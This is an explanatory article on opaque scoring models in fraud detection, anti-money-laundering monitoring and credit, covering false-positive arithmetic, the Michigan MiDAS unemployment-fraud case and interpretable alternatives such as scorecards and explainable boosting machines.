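# Black-box AI models in high-stakes financial decisions: interpretability, false positives and validation

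## How scoring models decide, and what counts as a false positive

Banks, lenders and payment firms use statistical models to judge whether a payment is fraudulent, whether a customer may be laundering money and whether a loan applicant is likely to repay. The model takes in data about a case and returns a number, the score, which the firm acts on. A 2024 survey for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, describes machine learning as long established in fraud detection and increasingly common in lending, where banks use it to score applicants, value collateral and set interest rates (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, *Regulating AI in the financial sector*).

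Many of the people these models flag or refuse have done nothing wrong, and the staff who handle their cases often cannot see why the model flagged or refused them. A black-box model is one whose path from inputs to output people cannot follow. Researchers and supervisors disagree about how to control such models. Some want firms to use models that people can understand. Others would keep black-box models and explain their outputs afterwards, test those outputs against what later happened, or rely on staff to review the decisions and customers to contest them. This disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a model does with a case and what counts as a mistake.

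### From data to score

For a card payment, the data might include the amount, the country where the card was issued, the number of different cards used from the same internet address in the past day, and the number of earlier declines. Stripe, a payments company, includes all of these in *Supported attributes*, its list of the data merchants can use to write their own anti-fraud rules. Its fraud model, Radar, uses more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment, according to *How we built it*, a 2023 account by a Stripe engineer.

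A firm usually builds its model from past cases whose outcome it knows. In a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, each characteristic x of a case has a weight w. The model computes z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where b is a constant, and turns the sum into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). In fraud detection, training searches for weights that give past frauds a high p and past legitimate payments a low one. Anyone with the weights can redo the sum. A points scorecard, the traditional tool of consumer lending, works in much the same way but with rounded numbers. It adds points for a long credit history, for example, and subtracts points for a missed payment.

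Boosted trees and neural networks cannot be written as one readable sum. A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and applies a non-linear function at each layer, so the effect of one input depends on the values of many others. Stripe started with logistic regression, moved to a combination of boosted trees and a neural network, and switched to a neural network alone in mid-2022.

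The score ranks cases by risk, and it need not be a probability. Radar's scores run from 0 to 99, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. A payment that scores 75 is rated riskier than one that scores 65, but that doesn't mean 75 in every 100 such payments are fraudulent. A score can be read that way only if the model outputs probabilities and is well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the cases it gives a 10% probability turn out bad.

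### From score to decision

A threshold turns the score into an action. By default, Stripe treats scores of 75 and above as high risk and blocks the payment. Scores from 65 to 74 count as elevated risk. Stripe lets these payments through, but merchants on some plans can send them to a queue for manual review. Scores below 65 count as normal.

The firm that builds the model and the firm that sets the threshold are often different. Visa supplies a risk score while a payment is awaiting authorisation, and the bank that issued the card decides how much risk to tolerate. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another without changing the model. Stripe tells businesses that use its authorisation scores that blocking more payments lets less fraud through but stops more legitimate customers. The right threshold depends on what each error costs. The threshold may also be hard to see, because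 it can itself come out of a model. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* now marks the fixed rule against high-risk payments as deprecated and offers "dynamic risk thresholds" as an alternative, and Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes each of the newer controls as using its own machine learning.

The sequence of data, score, threshold and action is common to fraud detection, anti-money-laundering monitoring and credit. Much else differs.

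| | Card and payment fraud | Anti-money-laundering monitoring | Credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model scores | A single payment | A customer's activity, or an alert about it | A loan application |
| Time available | Milliseconds | Days or weeks | Seconds to days |
| Possible actions | Approve, check further, block | Close the alert, investigate, report to the authorities | Approve, adjust the price, refuse |
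| False positive | A legitimate payment flagged as suspect | A legitimate customer flagged as suspect | A borrower who would have repaid, scored as a likely defaulter |
| Usual evidence of the truth | The cardholder disputes the payment, or does not | An investigator's judgement | Repayment or default, if the lender made the loan |

Card payment decisions happen too quickly for a person to take part in the initial decision. Radar, for example, has less than 100 milliseconds to answer after the customer clicks. Investigators later gather evidence on suspect transactions. *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on automating that work, describes how their findings are usually fed back into the system as new rules or retraining data.

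Anti-money-laundering monitoring is slower and has more stages. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) issues to US bank examiners, describes these stages. An automated system or an employee raises an alert about unusual activity. An investigator examines it, and a final decision maker (one person or a committee) decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities. The bank normally has 30 days to file, starting when a review finds the activity suspicious, not when the alert is raised. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) describes a similar process in other countries, where bank officers either dismiss an alarm or pass it to a national financial intelligence unit.

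The model's place in that chain varies. At a bank described in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), 70 to 100 fixed rules raise the alerts, and a machine-learning model then scores them. The bank tested two uses of the score. In one, the system automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, and a dedicated team checked the closed alerts. In the other, planners used the score to decide which alerts investigators should take up first. In both uses, the model can only discard or reorder alerts that the rules have raised, so it cannot find a launderer the rules missed.

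In credit, the score usually estimates the probability that the applicant will default. A lender may refuse everyone above some level of risk and charge more to the riskier applicants it accepts, so the score also affects people who get the loan.

### Four outcomes and the base rate

When a model's output comes down to flagging a case or leaving it alone, there are four possible outcomes. A true positive is a bad case that the model flags, and a false negative is one it misses. A false positive is a legitimate case that the model flags, and a true negative is one it leaves alone. Recall is the share of all bad cases that the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all legitimate cases that it flags. The false alert share is the share of flagged cases that are legitimate. Research papers, including *Deep Learning Methods for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2020), tend to report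 its complement, precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are bad.

The false positive rate and the false alert share have similar names but can differ greatly. The difference depends on the base rate, which is how common the bad outcome is among all cases. For example, a model might screen 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

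| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The model flags 90% of fraudulent payments and only 1% of legitimate ones. Yet 9,990 of its 10,890 alerts, about 92%, are false. Legitimate payments are so much more common that the 1% flagged by mistake outnumber the frauds caught by about eleven to one.

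The false alert share is f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + rb], where b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. If one case in 100 were bad instead of one in 1,000, the same model's false alert share would be about 52%. If one case in ten were bad, it would be 9%. At the original base rate, with recall unchanged, the model would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% to lower the share to 50%.

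The numbers in this example are close to real ones. Stripe also puts fraud at roughly one payment in 1,000, and reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Both figures are rounded and come from Stripe itself, and its account doesn't give the share of fraud that Radar catches. Even if Radar caught every fraud, at these rates it would block about 1,000 fraudulent payments and 999 legitimate ones in every million.

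Accuracy, the share of all cases that a model gets right, hides the problem. A model that flagged nothing would classify 99.9% of the payments in the example correctly, compared with only 99.0% for the model in the table. *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud* (2019) rejects accuracy as a guide for this reason. Precision can also mislead when researchers measure it on data with an artificial base rate. The data behind *Detecting Fraudulent Accounts on Blockchain* (2019) contained nearly all the known frauds but only a small sample of ordinary accounts, which made fraud look far more common than it is. The study therefore relied on the false positive rate, which does not depend on how common fraud is.

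Industry usage adds to the confusion by calling the false alert share a false positive rate. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) cites "false positives rates" of 95–98% for the rule systems that banks use to detect laundering, but this is a false alert share. A true false positive rate that high would mean that the rules flag nearly every honest customer. The "over 90%" in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* and the "over 98%" in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* are also false alert shares. All three papers take their numbers from earlier publications, so the figures are better evidence of what the industry believes than of what any particular bank has measured.

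A high share of false alerts is hard to reduce, but not inevitable. On data from a real bank, the model in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization* removed 80% of the false positives the rules had produced and kept over 90% of the true ones. If a bank where 97 of every 100 alerts are false got the same result, it would be left with about 19 false alerts and 3 true ones, and its investigators would still spend most of their time on innocent customers. Much lower shares of false alerts are possible when the target is narrow. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports that over 89% of alerts from a machine-learning system for finding money mules (people whose accounts criminals use to move funds) were worthwhile, compared with 61% from the rule-based reports already in use.

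### Who counts as a false positive

All these measures assume that somebody knows which cases were truly bad. This is roughly true for card payments, because cardholders who see a charge they did not make usually complain, at least when the payment went through.

In anti-money-laundering work, banks seldom learn whether a customer they flagged committed a crime. The FFIEC gives examples of innocent events that can set off an alert, such as an inheritance, a gift or the sale of a house. If an investigator recognises one of these and closes the alert, it counts as a false positive. If the investigator stays suspicious and the bank files a SAR, it counts as a true positive. But the bank has no duty to confirm that a crime took place, and the FFIEC describes the decision to file as "an inherently subjective judgment". A "true positive" therefore often means only that a bank found the customer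 suspicious enough to report. An innocent customer who is reported can't correct the record, because US law forbids the bank to tell anyone involved in the transaction about the report. Records of closed alerts may also be sparse, since under guidance published by the NCUA (2025), the US regulator of credit unions, institutions are encouraged but not required to document a decision not to file.

In credit, a false positive is a borrower who would have repaid but whom the model scores as a likely defaulter. If the lender refuses the loan, it never finds out that the borrower would have repaid. Even when the model is perfectly calibrated, the lender's threshold for refusing loans can create false positives. If a lender rejects everyone with an estimated default probability above 10%, it rejects the applicants scored at 20%, four in five of whom would have repaid.

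### What makes a model a black box

A model can be opaque because it is complex or because its workings are secret. A bank that trains its own neural network can inspect every parameter and still be unable to trace how the inputs led to a particular score. A vendor's scorecard may be simple, but the bank that buys it can't trace its scores either if the vendor won't disclose how it works. Disclosure would solve the problem of secrecy but do little to make a complex model easier to understand.

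Both are common in finance. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), another Financial Stability Institute paper, attributes the opacity of neural networks to their layers of parameters, which interact in non-linear ways that make it impossible to attribute an output conclusively to combinations of the inputs. The paper also notes that vendors may be reluctant to explain how a proprietary model works or how they trained it. It cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the responding firms only partially understood the AI they used, because they relied on third-party models.

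Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability, two words that people often use interchangeably. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand a model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at an output. Explainability is the extent to which a person can be given reasons why the model produced that output. An interpretable model, such as a points scorecard whose full calculation a person can read and check, is also explainable. An explainable model is not necessarily interpretable, because a separate method can produce an account of a black-box model's output afterwards (a post-hoc explanation) without making its workings any clearer. Usage is not settled, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the two words the other way round.

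On their account, both properties come in degrees. A decision tree is a standard example of an interpretable model, but they cite research suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules or nodes, and a tree with several hundred branches is far beyond that. A supervisor asked whether a model is explainable may have to answer "yes, to a certain extent", and how much is enough depends on the use and on who is asking. The same model might be explainable enough to sort alerts for an investigator but not nearly enough to refuse someone a mortgage.

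## Why false alarms from an opaque model are hard to oversee

How closely investigators can examine each alert depends partly on how many alerts they receive and how many of those are false. People in the industry most often quote a false alert share of 90 to 95% for anti-money-laundering alerts, but the sourcing for this figure is weaker than its popularity suggests.

### Where the 90–95% figure comes from

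Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post for the software vendor DataVisor, credits the range to a report by the consultancy PwC. PwC later gave a wider range, 90 to 99%, in a brochure offering banks help with compliance costs. By 2026, vendors were quoting the figure without a source. Irwin, an executive at Shufti, which sells screening software, calls 95% the industry's "dirty secret benchmark" in *Under AMLA, 95% false positives become a regulator's problem* (2026). Sayari's *Alert Adjudication and the AMLA Standard* (2026) repeats 90–95% and recommends Sayari's own data service as the solution. Furst was writing about systems that monitor transactions, but Irwin and Sayari apply the figure mainly to systems that compare names with sanctions lists and other watchlists.

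Vendors' claims about improvement need the same care. Sayari advertises a fall in false positives from about 95% to about 25%. Its example starts with 10,000 alerts a day, of which 9,000 to 9,500 are false, and ends with about 2,500 false ones. The 25% is those 2,500 divided by the original 10,000 alerts. If the 500 to 1,000 genuine alerts are still there, between 71% and 83% of the remaining alerts would be false.

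Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, gives a wider range, drawing on 63 interviews and a review of published material. He estimates that roughly 70 to 95% of alerts are false and that 2 to 10% lead to a report to the authorities, though he warns that the data are hard to collect. Redhead is a former head of strategic intelligence at HSBC and also advises technology vendors.

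The available first-hand counts are old. In *Getting to Effectiveness*, a study begun in 2018 by the Bank Policy Institute, a US banking trade group, 19 banks reported that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about four for every 100 alerts. This ratio is only a rough guide to the share of false alerts, because one SAR can cover several alerts and a SAR doesn't prove a crime. Banks that kept track said that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of their SARs. That figure may understate how useful the SARs were, because police can use one without contacting the bank. The institute published the study to support reform of the reporting rules.

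The accounting firm EY (2018) interviewed compliance leaders at banks in Europe and the Middle East in late 2017 about what happened to their alerts. Their answers varied widely by line of business.

| Average share of alerts | Retail | Corporate | Wealth | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led to a SAR | 14% | 6% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Investigated further, no SAR | 9.1% | 10% | 14% | 6.2% |
| Came from data errors | 1.1% | 15% | 0.3% | 9% |
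| Closed at the first review | 75.7% | 69% | 84.7% | 84.6% |

If every alert that doesn't lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR) counts as false, 86% of alerts in retail banking are false and 99.8% in markets, a difference that a single figure for the industry doesn't show. EY found it common in markets for a whole year of alerts to produce no SARs.

Much of this volume comes from older systems that apply fixed rules, not from AI. The banks in EY's survey blamed their rule-based systems for the poor quality of alerts, and only some had begun to use other methods. *Anti-Money Laundering Compliance Using Feature Engineering with SQL Analytics, TF-IDF and Oversampling* (Andreescu, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) also attributes high numbers of false alerts to rigid rules, but the machine-learning model it presents still produces many. The model's reported recall of 0.991 and F1 score (the harmonic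 mean of precision and recall) of 0.528 imply a precision of about 36%, so about 64% of the cases it flagged were false.

Vendors and compliance staff told Redhead that applying machine learning to the alerts raised by rules could cut false ones by 40 to 50%. If 95% of alerts are false, halving the false ones would still leave about 90% of the remaining alerts false at best. Careful tuning of the rules may achieve as much. One head of monitoring at a European institution told Redhead that regularly adjusting a rule-based system had helped more than 30% of its alerts lead to reports, but other compliance officials doubted that the approach would work easily in a large multinational bank.

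### When a false alarm is worth raising

These figures sound like evidence of failure, but a firm can have good reason to accept many false alarms. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a payment a probability p of being fraudulent. If the firm blocks the payment, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_FP, the cost of a false positive. If it lets the payment through, it makes a mistake with probability p, at a cost of C_FN, the cost of a missed fraud. Blocking is cheaper on average when

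(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a false decline costs $20 and a missed fraud costs $480, blocking a payment breaks even at a fraud probability of 20/500, or 4%. Of 100 payments scored at 4%, 96 are legitimate and four are fraudulent, so blocking them all costs 96 × $20 = $1,920 and letting them all through costs 4 × $480 = $1,920. If the firm blocks 100 payments scored at 5%, it loses $1,900 on the 95 legitimate ones and saves $2,400 on the five frauds, so it comes out $500 ahead even though 95% of the flags are false.

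A high share of false alerts therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is bad. But under the rule, every payment that a calibrated model flags has at least a 4% chance of being fraudulent, so in the long run no more than 96% of its flags can be false. If 98% of this firm's flags were false, either its model would be badly calibrated or its threshold would be too low for its costs. A threshold that low would make sense only if a missed fraud cost at least 49 times as much as a false decline, and here it costs 24 times as much.

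It is harder to decide whose costs to include in the formula. The firm's $20 might cover its lost fee and a call to customer service, but it leaves out the trouble caused to a customer whose card fails at a petrol station or on the day the rent is due. If that trouble is worth another $60, C_FP rises to $80 and the threshold to about 14%. Using the same model, the firm would then approve every payment scored between 4% and 14%, all of which it now blocks. A firm that counts only its own losses will block too many payments from society's point of view, and tests of the model's accuracy won't reveal this.

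In anti-money-laundering work, regulators push the threshold down further. A false alert mainly costs the bank investigators' time; a vendor specialist told Redhead that handling typically accounts for over 90% of an alert's cost. If the bank misses a launderer, it can be fined. Redhead cites an analysis by the financial consultancy Duff and Phelps, which found that 22% of regulatory fines in the US, Europe and Asia-Pacific between 2015 and 2020 concerned failures in monitoring and reporting. US authorities have fined banks for capping alerts at the number their investigators could handle, with good reason, since the caps left suspicious activity unreported. But these fines raise the bank's C_FN, while its calculation still leaves out the costs to innocent customers.

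### Michigan's automated fraud findings

An organisation can also profit from a false accusation, in which case C_FP is below zero and, by the formula, it should flag everyone. Michigan's unemployment insurance system came close to this. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The agency added penalties of two to four times the overpaid benefits. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that penalties and interest in the agency's contingent fund had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. The fund also held money from people who had committed fraud, and its growth doesn't prove that anyone wanted false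 findings, but it does mean that the agency was under little financial pressure to avoid them.

MiDAS ran on rules. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and explained that it followed "logic trees", fixed sequences of yes-or-no conditions. It looked first for discrepancies between what employers had paid and what claimants had reported. An earlier opinion from the same court described a formula that spread a person's quarterly income evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in every week, so an honest claim for the seven weeks without work would look like concealed income.

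MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 days (14 if they received paper mail), the system found by default that they had committed fraud. It could also find fraud when people did answer, if they chose certain multiple-choice options, even if they also said that they hadn't meant to give false information. The law penalised intentional deception, but the program could not judge intent. The notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid but gave no reason for concluding that the claimant had lied. If nobody appealed within 30 days, the system demanded repayment, and if the claimant did not pay, the state seized tax refunds and then wages.

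Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, stopped claiming benefits in 2013. A staff member opened a fraud case against her in 2014, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She didn't respond, and in May 2015 the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She discovered the full debt on her credit report while considering bankruptcy, and she filed for bankruptcy in 2016. She admitted in court that she had deleted some of the agency's notifications and neglected its letters. Even so, the agency needed little evidence to find fraud, since it relied on an unanswered form.

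Press reports often give MiDAS an error rate of 93%. The Associated Press (2017) attributed the number to Sander Levin, the congressman who had requested a review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts behind it. The state had re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 automated findings and decided that 20,965 of them, or 93.5%, were not fraud. This figure is the share of false alerts in the first batch of cases and doesn't measure what proportion of all honest claimants MiDAS flagged for fraud.

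Later batches gave lower figures. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reported that reviewers had reversed about 47.5% of the cases they had looked at that year. The fullest count, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017), covers 62,784 penalty cases in which nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator. In total, they reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. In most of the reversed cases, according to the agency, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, so many of these people owed some money but not the penalty.

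The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators prevented some false findings, although the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest. Even so, investigators got more than two in five wrong, by the state's later judgement. According to the court, staff who decided fraud cases used the same logic trees as the computer. If so, their review was not an independent check on those rules.

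Redress was slow. The state turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later banned findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. According to the University of Michigan (2024), about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement. The agency's supervisors won judgment in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, 2023) because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

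Gilman's *Code and Consequences* (2026) describes automated fraud detection systems in public benefits as opaque "black boxes" that have wrongly accused thousands of people around the world. MiDAS was a black box to claimants because its notices never explained the logic behind the accusation. But the agency had written the logic trees itself, so the opacity came from secrecy rather than complexity.

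Michigan's errors came to light because claimants sued, a congressman pressed for a review and the state reopened its files. Customers whose bank closes their account after a money-laundering alert have fewer ways to expose an error. The bank can't tell them whether it has filed a SAR, and its investigators seldom learn whether a suspicion was correct. So a bank would struggle to identify its wrongful closures even if it wanted to count them.

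### What opacity adds

The Michigan case shows that readable rules can harm tens of thousands of people when nobody checks them. It also shows that readable rules make errors easier to trace and correct once somebody does. A reviewer who sees that averaged wages produced one false finding can identify the faulty formula and search for every other case it affected. The agency can then correct the formula and reopen those cases together.

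A black-box model may produce thousands of false alerts with a common cause that the bank has no way to recognise. The cause might be a payroll company that has changed how it labels salaries, or a combination of inputs that the model has wrongly learned to treat as suspicious. In EY's survey, data errors produced 15% of alerts in corporate banking, which suggests that such faults are common. An analyst can still group false alerts by customer type, country or payment channel to look for clusters. These may show where the errors fall but not why, and the bank can't be sure that retraining will remove the cause. Until someone finds the cause, investigators will clear the alerts one at a time, and each will look like an isolated mistake.

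Investigators who clear false alerts all day may also stop looking closely. Osterrieder (2025), in teaching slides on anti-money-laundering compliance, describes analysts who have 30 to 60 minutes for each alert, with hundreds waiting, and begin to approve closures as a formality. Osterrieder doesn't measure this pattern, but other sources show that the workload is heavy. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute's study employed over 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering compliance. Even if all of them had only reviewed alerts, each would have faced more than 1,100 a year. EY found that 67% of investigators worked on the first review, whose purpose is to remove obvious false positives.

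Habitual clearing is hard to detect from results. Where 95% of alerts are false, an investigator who closes every alert unread will be right 95% of the time. The habit also changes the cost rule, which assumed that a flag always stops the fraud. If reviewers recognise only a share q of the frauds that reach them, the threshold becomes C_FP / (C_FP + q × C_FN). With the earlier costs and q at one half, it rises from 4% to 7.7%. Alerts that fall between these two thresholds are no longer worth raising when the team is tired, and adding more of them may tire the team further.

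Opacity makes false alarms harder to oversee because it hides the reasons a reviewer could check. A rule-based alert might show that a customer made five cash deposits just below the reporting limit in one week, so the investigator can ask whether the customer runs a shop. A risk score of 87 with no explanation gives the investigator nothing specific to ask about. However, if a black-box model ranks cases better than the rules do, investigators get fewer useless alerts, and that might help their attention more than a clear reason for each alert would.

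Reviewers' decisions can then shape the next version of the model. Redhead describes banks that train models on past investigations, so that new alerts rank higher if they resemble alerts that led to reports and lower if they resemble alerts that investigators dismissed. At some banks, the model closes the lowest-ranked alerts automatically. Cardholders' complaints partly check this process in card fraud. Money laundering has almost no equivalent because launderers leave no clear sign of their crimes, as a monitoring specialist told Redhead.

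Suppose that 1,000 alerts of a certain kind include 50 real cases of laundering, and that hurried investigators recognise only 25 of them. The training data will show a rate of 2.5% when the true rate is 5%. A model that fits this data perfectly will score such alerts at 2.5%. If the bank automatically closes everything that scores below 4%, it will close all of them, including the half of the real cases that investigators used to catch. If it then records those closures as legitimate, the next model will score such alerts even lower. The same process can harm innocent people. If investigators are too quick to report customers who send money to a particular country, the model learns to flag more such customers, and the resulting reports seem to confirm that it was right.

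This could also happen with a readable model, but a person reading a scorecard can see how many points it gives for transfers to that country and ask what justifies them. In a neural network, the influence of investigators' past habits is spread over thousands of parameters, and the model may pick up those habits through other inputs correlated with the country. Testing the model against the investigators' own verdicts will not expose the problem, because the verdicts reflect the same habits.

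When a vendor supplies the model, the bank may not know which inputs it uses. Staff then can't tell whether a wrong score came from a mistake in the customer's record, from outside data the vendor bought or from the model itself. They also can't tell whether the score repeats information they already have. An investigator might treat a high score and a recent change of address as two separate reasons for suspicion, even though the change of address caused the high score.

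The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey with the Financial Conduct Authority that drew 118 responses, found that 46% of firms using or planning to use AI reported only a partial understanding of it, largely because they relied on outside suppliers. Another 34% claimed a complete understanding. The firms rated themselves, and each gave a single answer for everything from fraud models to office software, so the survey can't show how well any bank understands the model that flags its customers. Gaps in understanding remained even though 81% of the firms already using AI had at least one tool for explaining their models.

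Firms are also relying more on suppliers, which provided a third of all AI uses in the survey, up from 17% in 2022, and 64% of those used in risk and compliance. The three largest model providers accounted for 44% of the providers that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. If one bank wrongly flags a customer, another bank may therefore repeat the error because it uses the same supplier's model.

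## The case for models that people can read

A bank that can't trace a black-box model's mistakes could use an interpretable model instead. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use interpretable models whenever a decision has serious consequences for people. Rudin mainly criticises post-hoc explanations, which many researchers see as a way to keep a black box and still account for its outputs.

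### Rudin's argument

A post-hoc explanation is often a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. Rudin objects that if the simpler model always matched the black box, the firm could use it alone. Otherwise, it is wrong about some cases, and people can't tell which. An explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, which Rudin considers enough to make both models untrustworthy.

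Two models can also give the same outputs but work in different ways. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. An investigator could make a similar mistake about a lender by approximating its model with postcodes when the model uses income.

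One weakness of the dilemma is that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "Your missed payments counted against you" can be true without describing the whole calculation. Rudin would call most such statements summaries or trends instead of explanations, but changing the name doesn't show that they are useless. Finding out how often they mislead people takes evidence as well as logic.

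The dilemma also doesn't show that an interpretable model would be as accurate as a black box, which Rudin argues separately. She says that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data form a table of meaningful inputs, such as income and payment history, and cites a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO as an example. Her theoretical reason is that many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that people can read at least one of them. A firm therefore has good reason to look for a readable model, but it may not find one.

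If Rudin is right about accuracy, a firm gives up very little by choosing an interpretable model. If she is wrong, the interpretable model will flag some innocent people whom a black box would not, and the firm must weigh that harm against the errors that a readable model lets it find and correct. Rudin's main policy proposal avoids this choice by banning black boxes, for certain high-stakes decisions, only where an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule that would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more willing to accept black boxes that perform better, with safeguards. But they also cite a suggestion in guidance for insurance supervisors to use simpler models where the risks are high, or to use complex models only to challenge and fine-tune traditional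 ones.

### Scoring an applicant with a scorecard

A points scorecard is among the easiest models to read. This invented example estimates the risk that a borrower will default.

| Applicant's record | Points |
|---|---|
| One missed payment in the past year | +1 |
| Two or more missed payments in the past year | +2 |
| Credit history shorter than two years | +1 |
| Card balances above 80% of their limits | +1 |
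| Five years or more with the same employer | −1 |

The log-odds of default, log(p / (1 − p)), equal the total points minus 3. A second table lists the conversions so the lender doesn't have to calculate them each time.

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk of default | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50% | 73.1% |

Suppose an applicant has missed one payment, has an 18-month credit history, uses 40% of her card limits and has worked for the same employer for six years. Her total is 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1, which gives an estimated risk of 11.9%. A lender that refuses everyone above 10% will turn her down. If the missed payment is a mistake in her records, anyone can see that removing it lowers her estimated risk to 4.7% and gets her the loan. A loan officer who learns that she missed the payment while in hospital can see how much it raised her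 estimated risk.

A short scorecard also gives staff fewer entries to mistype. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of entries, over half of its questionnaires will contain an error. If the errors are independent, the share is about 73%, compared with about 4% for the four inputs in this scorecard.

Experts can choose the points by hand, but an algorithm can also learn them from data. RiskSLIM, which Rudin helped to develop, looks for the whole-number points b₁, …, bₚ, each between −10 and 10, that minimise

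average prediction loss + λ × (number of non-zero points).

The prediction loss is high when the model gives a low probability to what happened. The penalty λ keeps the scorecard short, because an input is included only if it reduces the loss by more than λ. The search is hard because 30 candidate inputs allow 21³⁰ possible scorecards, and the algorithm has to rule out most of them without trying them. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is much easier, but Rudin warns that it tends not to produce accurate scorecards.

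### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

A scorecard treats everyone with a credit history of less than two years alike. A generalised additive model can draw finer distinctions by giving each input a curve:

log-odds = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here b is a constant, and fᵢ(xᵢ) is the amount input i adds to the score at its current value. The last sum contains a few pairwise terms for inputs that matter in combination. For example, a large payment at 3 a.m. may be riskier than its size and timing suggest separately.

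The explainable boosting machine learns these curves with small decision trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues introduced it in *InterpretML* (2019) as part of a free software package from Microsoft. In a credit model, it might start by giving every borrower the average default risk, say 10%. It then fits a small tree to the errors using only one input, such as missed payments. If 30% of borrowers with two missed payments defaulted, the tree detects the higher risk, and the algorithm raises the missed-payments curve slightly at that point. It recalculates the errors and repeats the process with income, then with each remaining input, before returning to the first. This can take as many as ten thousand rounds, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025).

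Because each step is small, the order of the inputs hardly matters. If low income explains some of the defaults among people who missed payments, the income curve can account for part of them before the missed-payments curve accounts for them all.

Ordinary boosted trees mix several inputs in one tree, so nobody can separate their effects by reading the trees. In an explainable boosting machine, thousands of trees that all use the same input add up to one stepped curve for that input. To score a case, the software looks up each input's value on its curve, adds the results and converts the total to a probability. This is fast enough to be practical for card payments.

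The inputs must also mean something to the reader. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli, 2026) applied the method to a public dataset of European card payments. The publishers of the data had replaced 28 of the 30 inputs with mathematical combinations of the original ones to protect privacy. A reviewer can therefore see exactly how much an input such as "V17" added to a score without being able to tell what the customer did.

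### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint fixes the direction in which an input can move the score. If a lender applies one to missed payments, an applicant with more of them can never get a lower estimated risk than an otherwise identical applicant with fewer. Without the constraint, a model might rate four missed payments as safer than three because a few people with four happened to repay.

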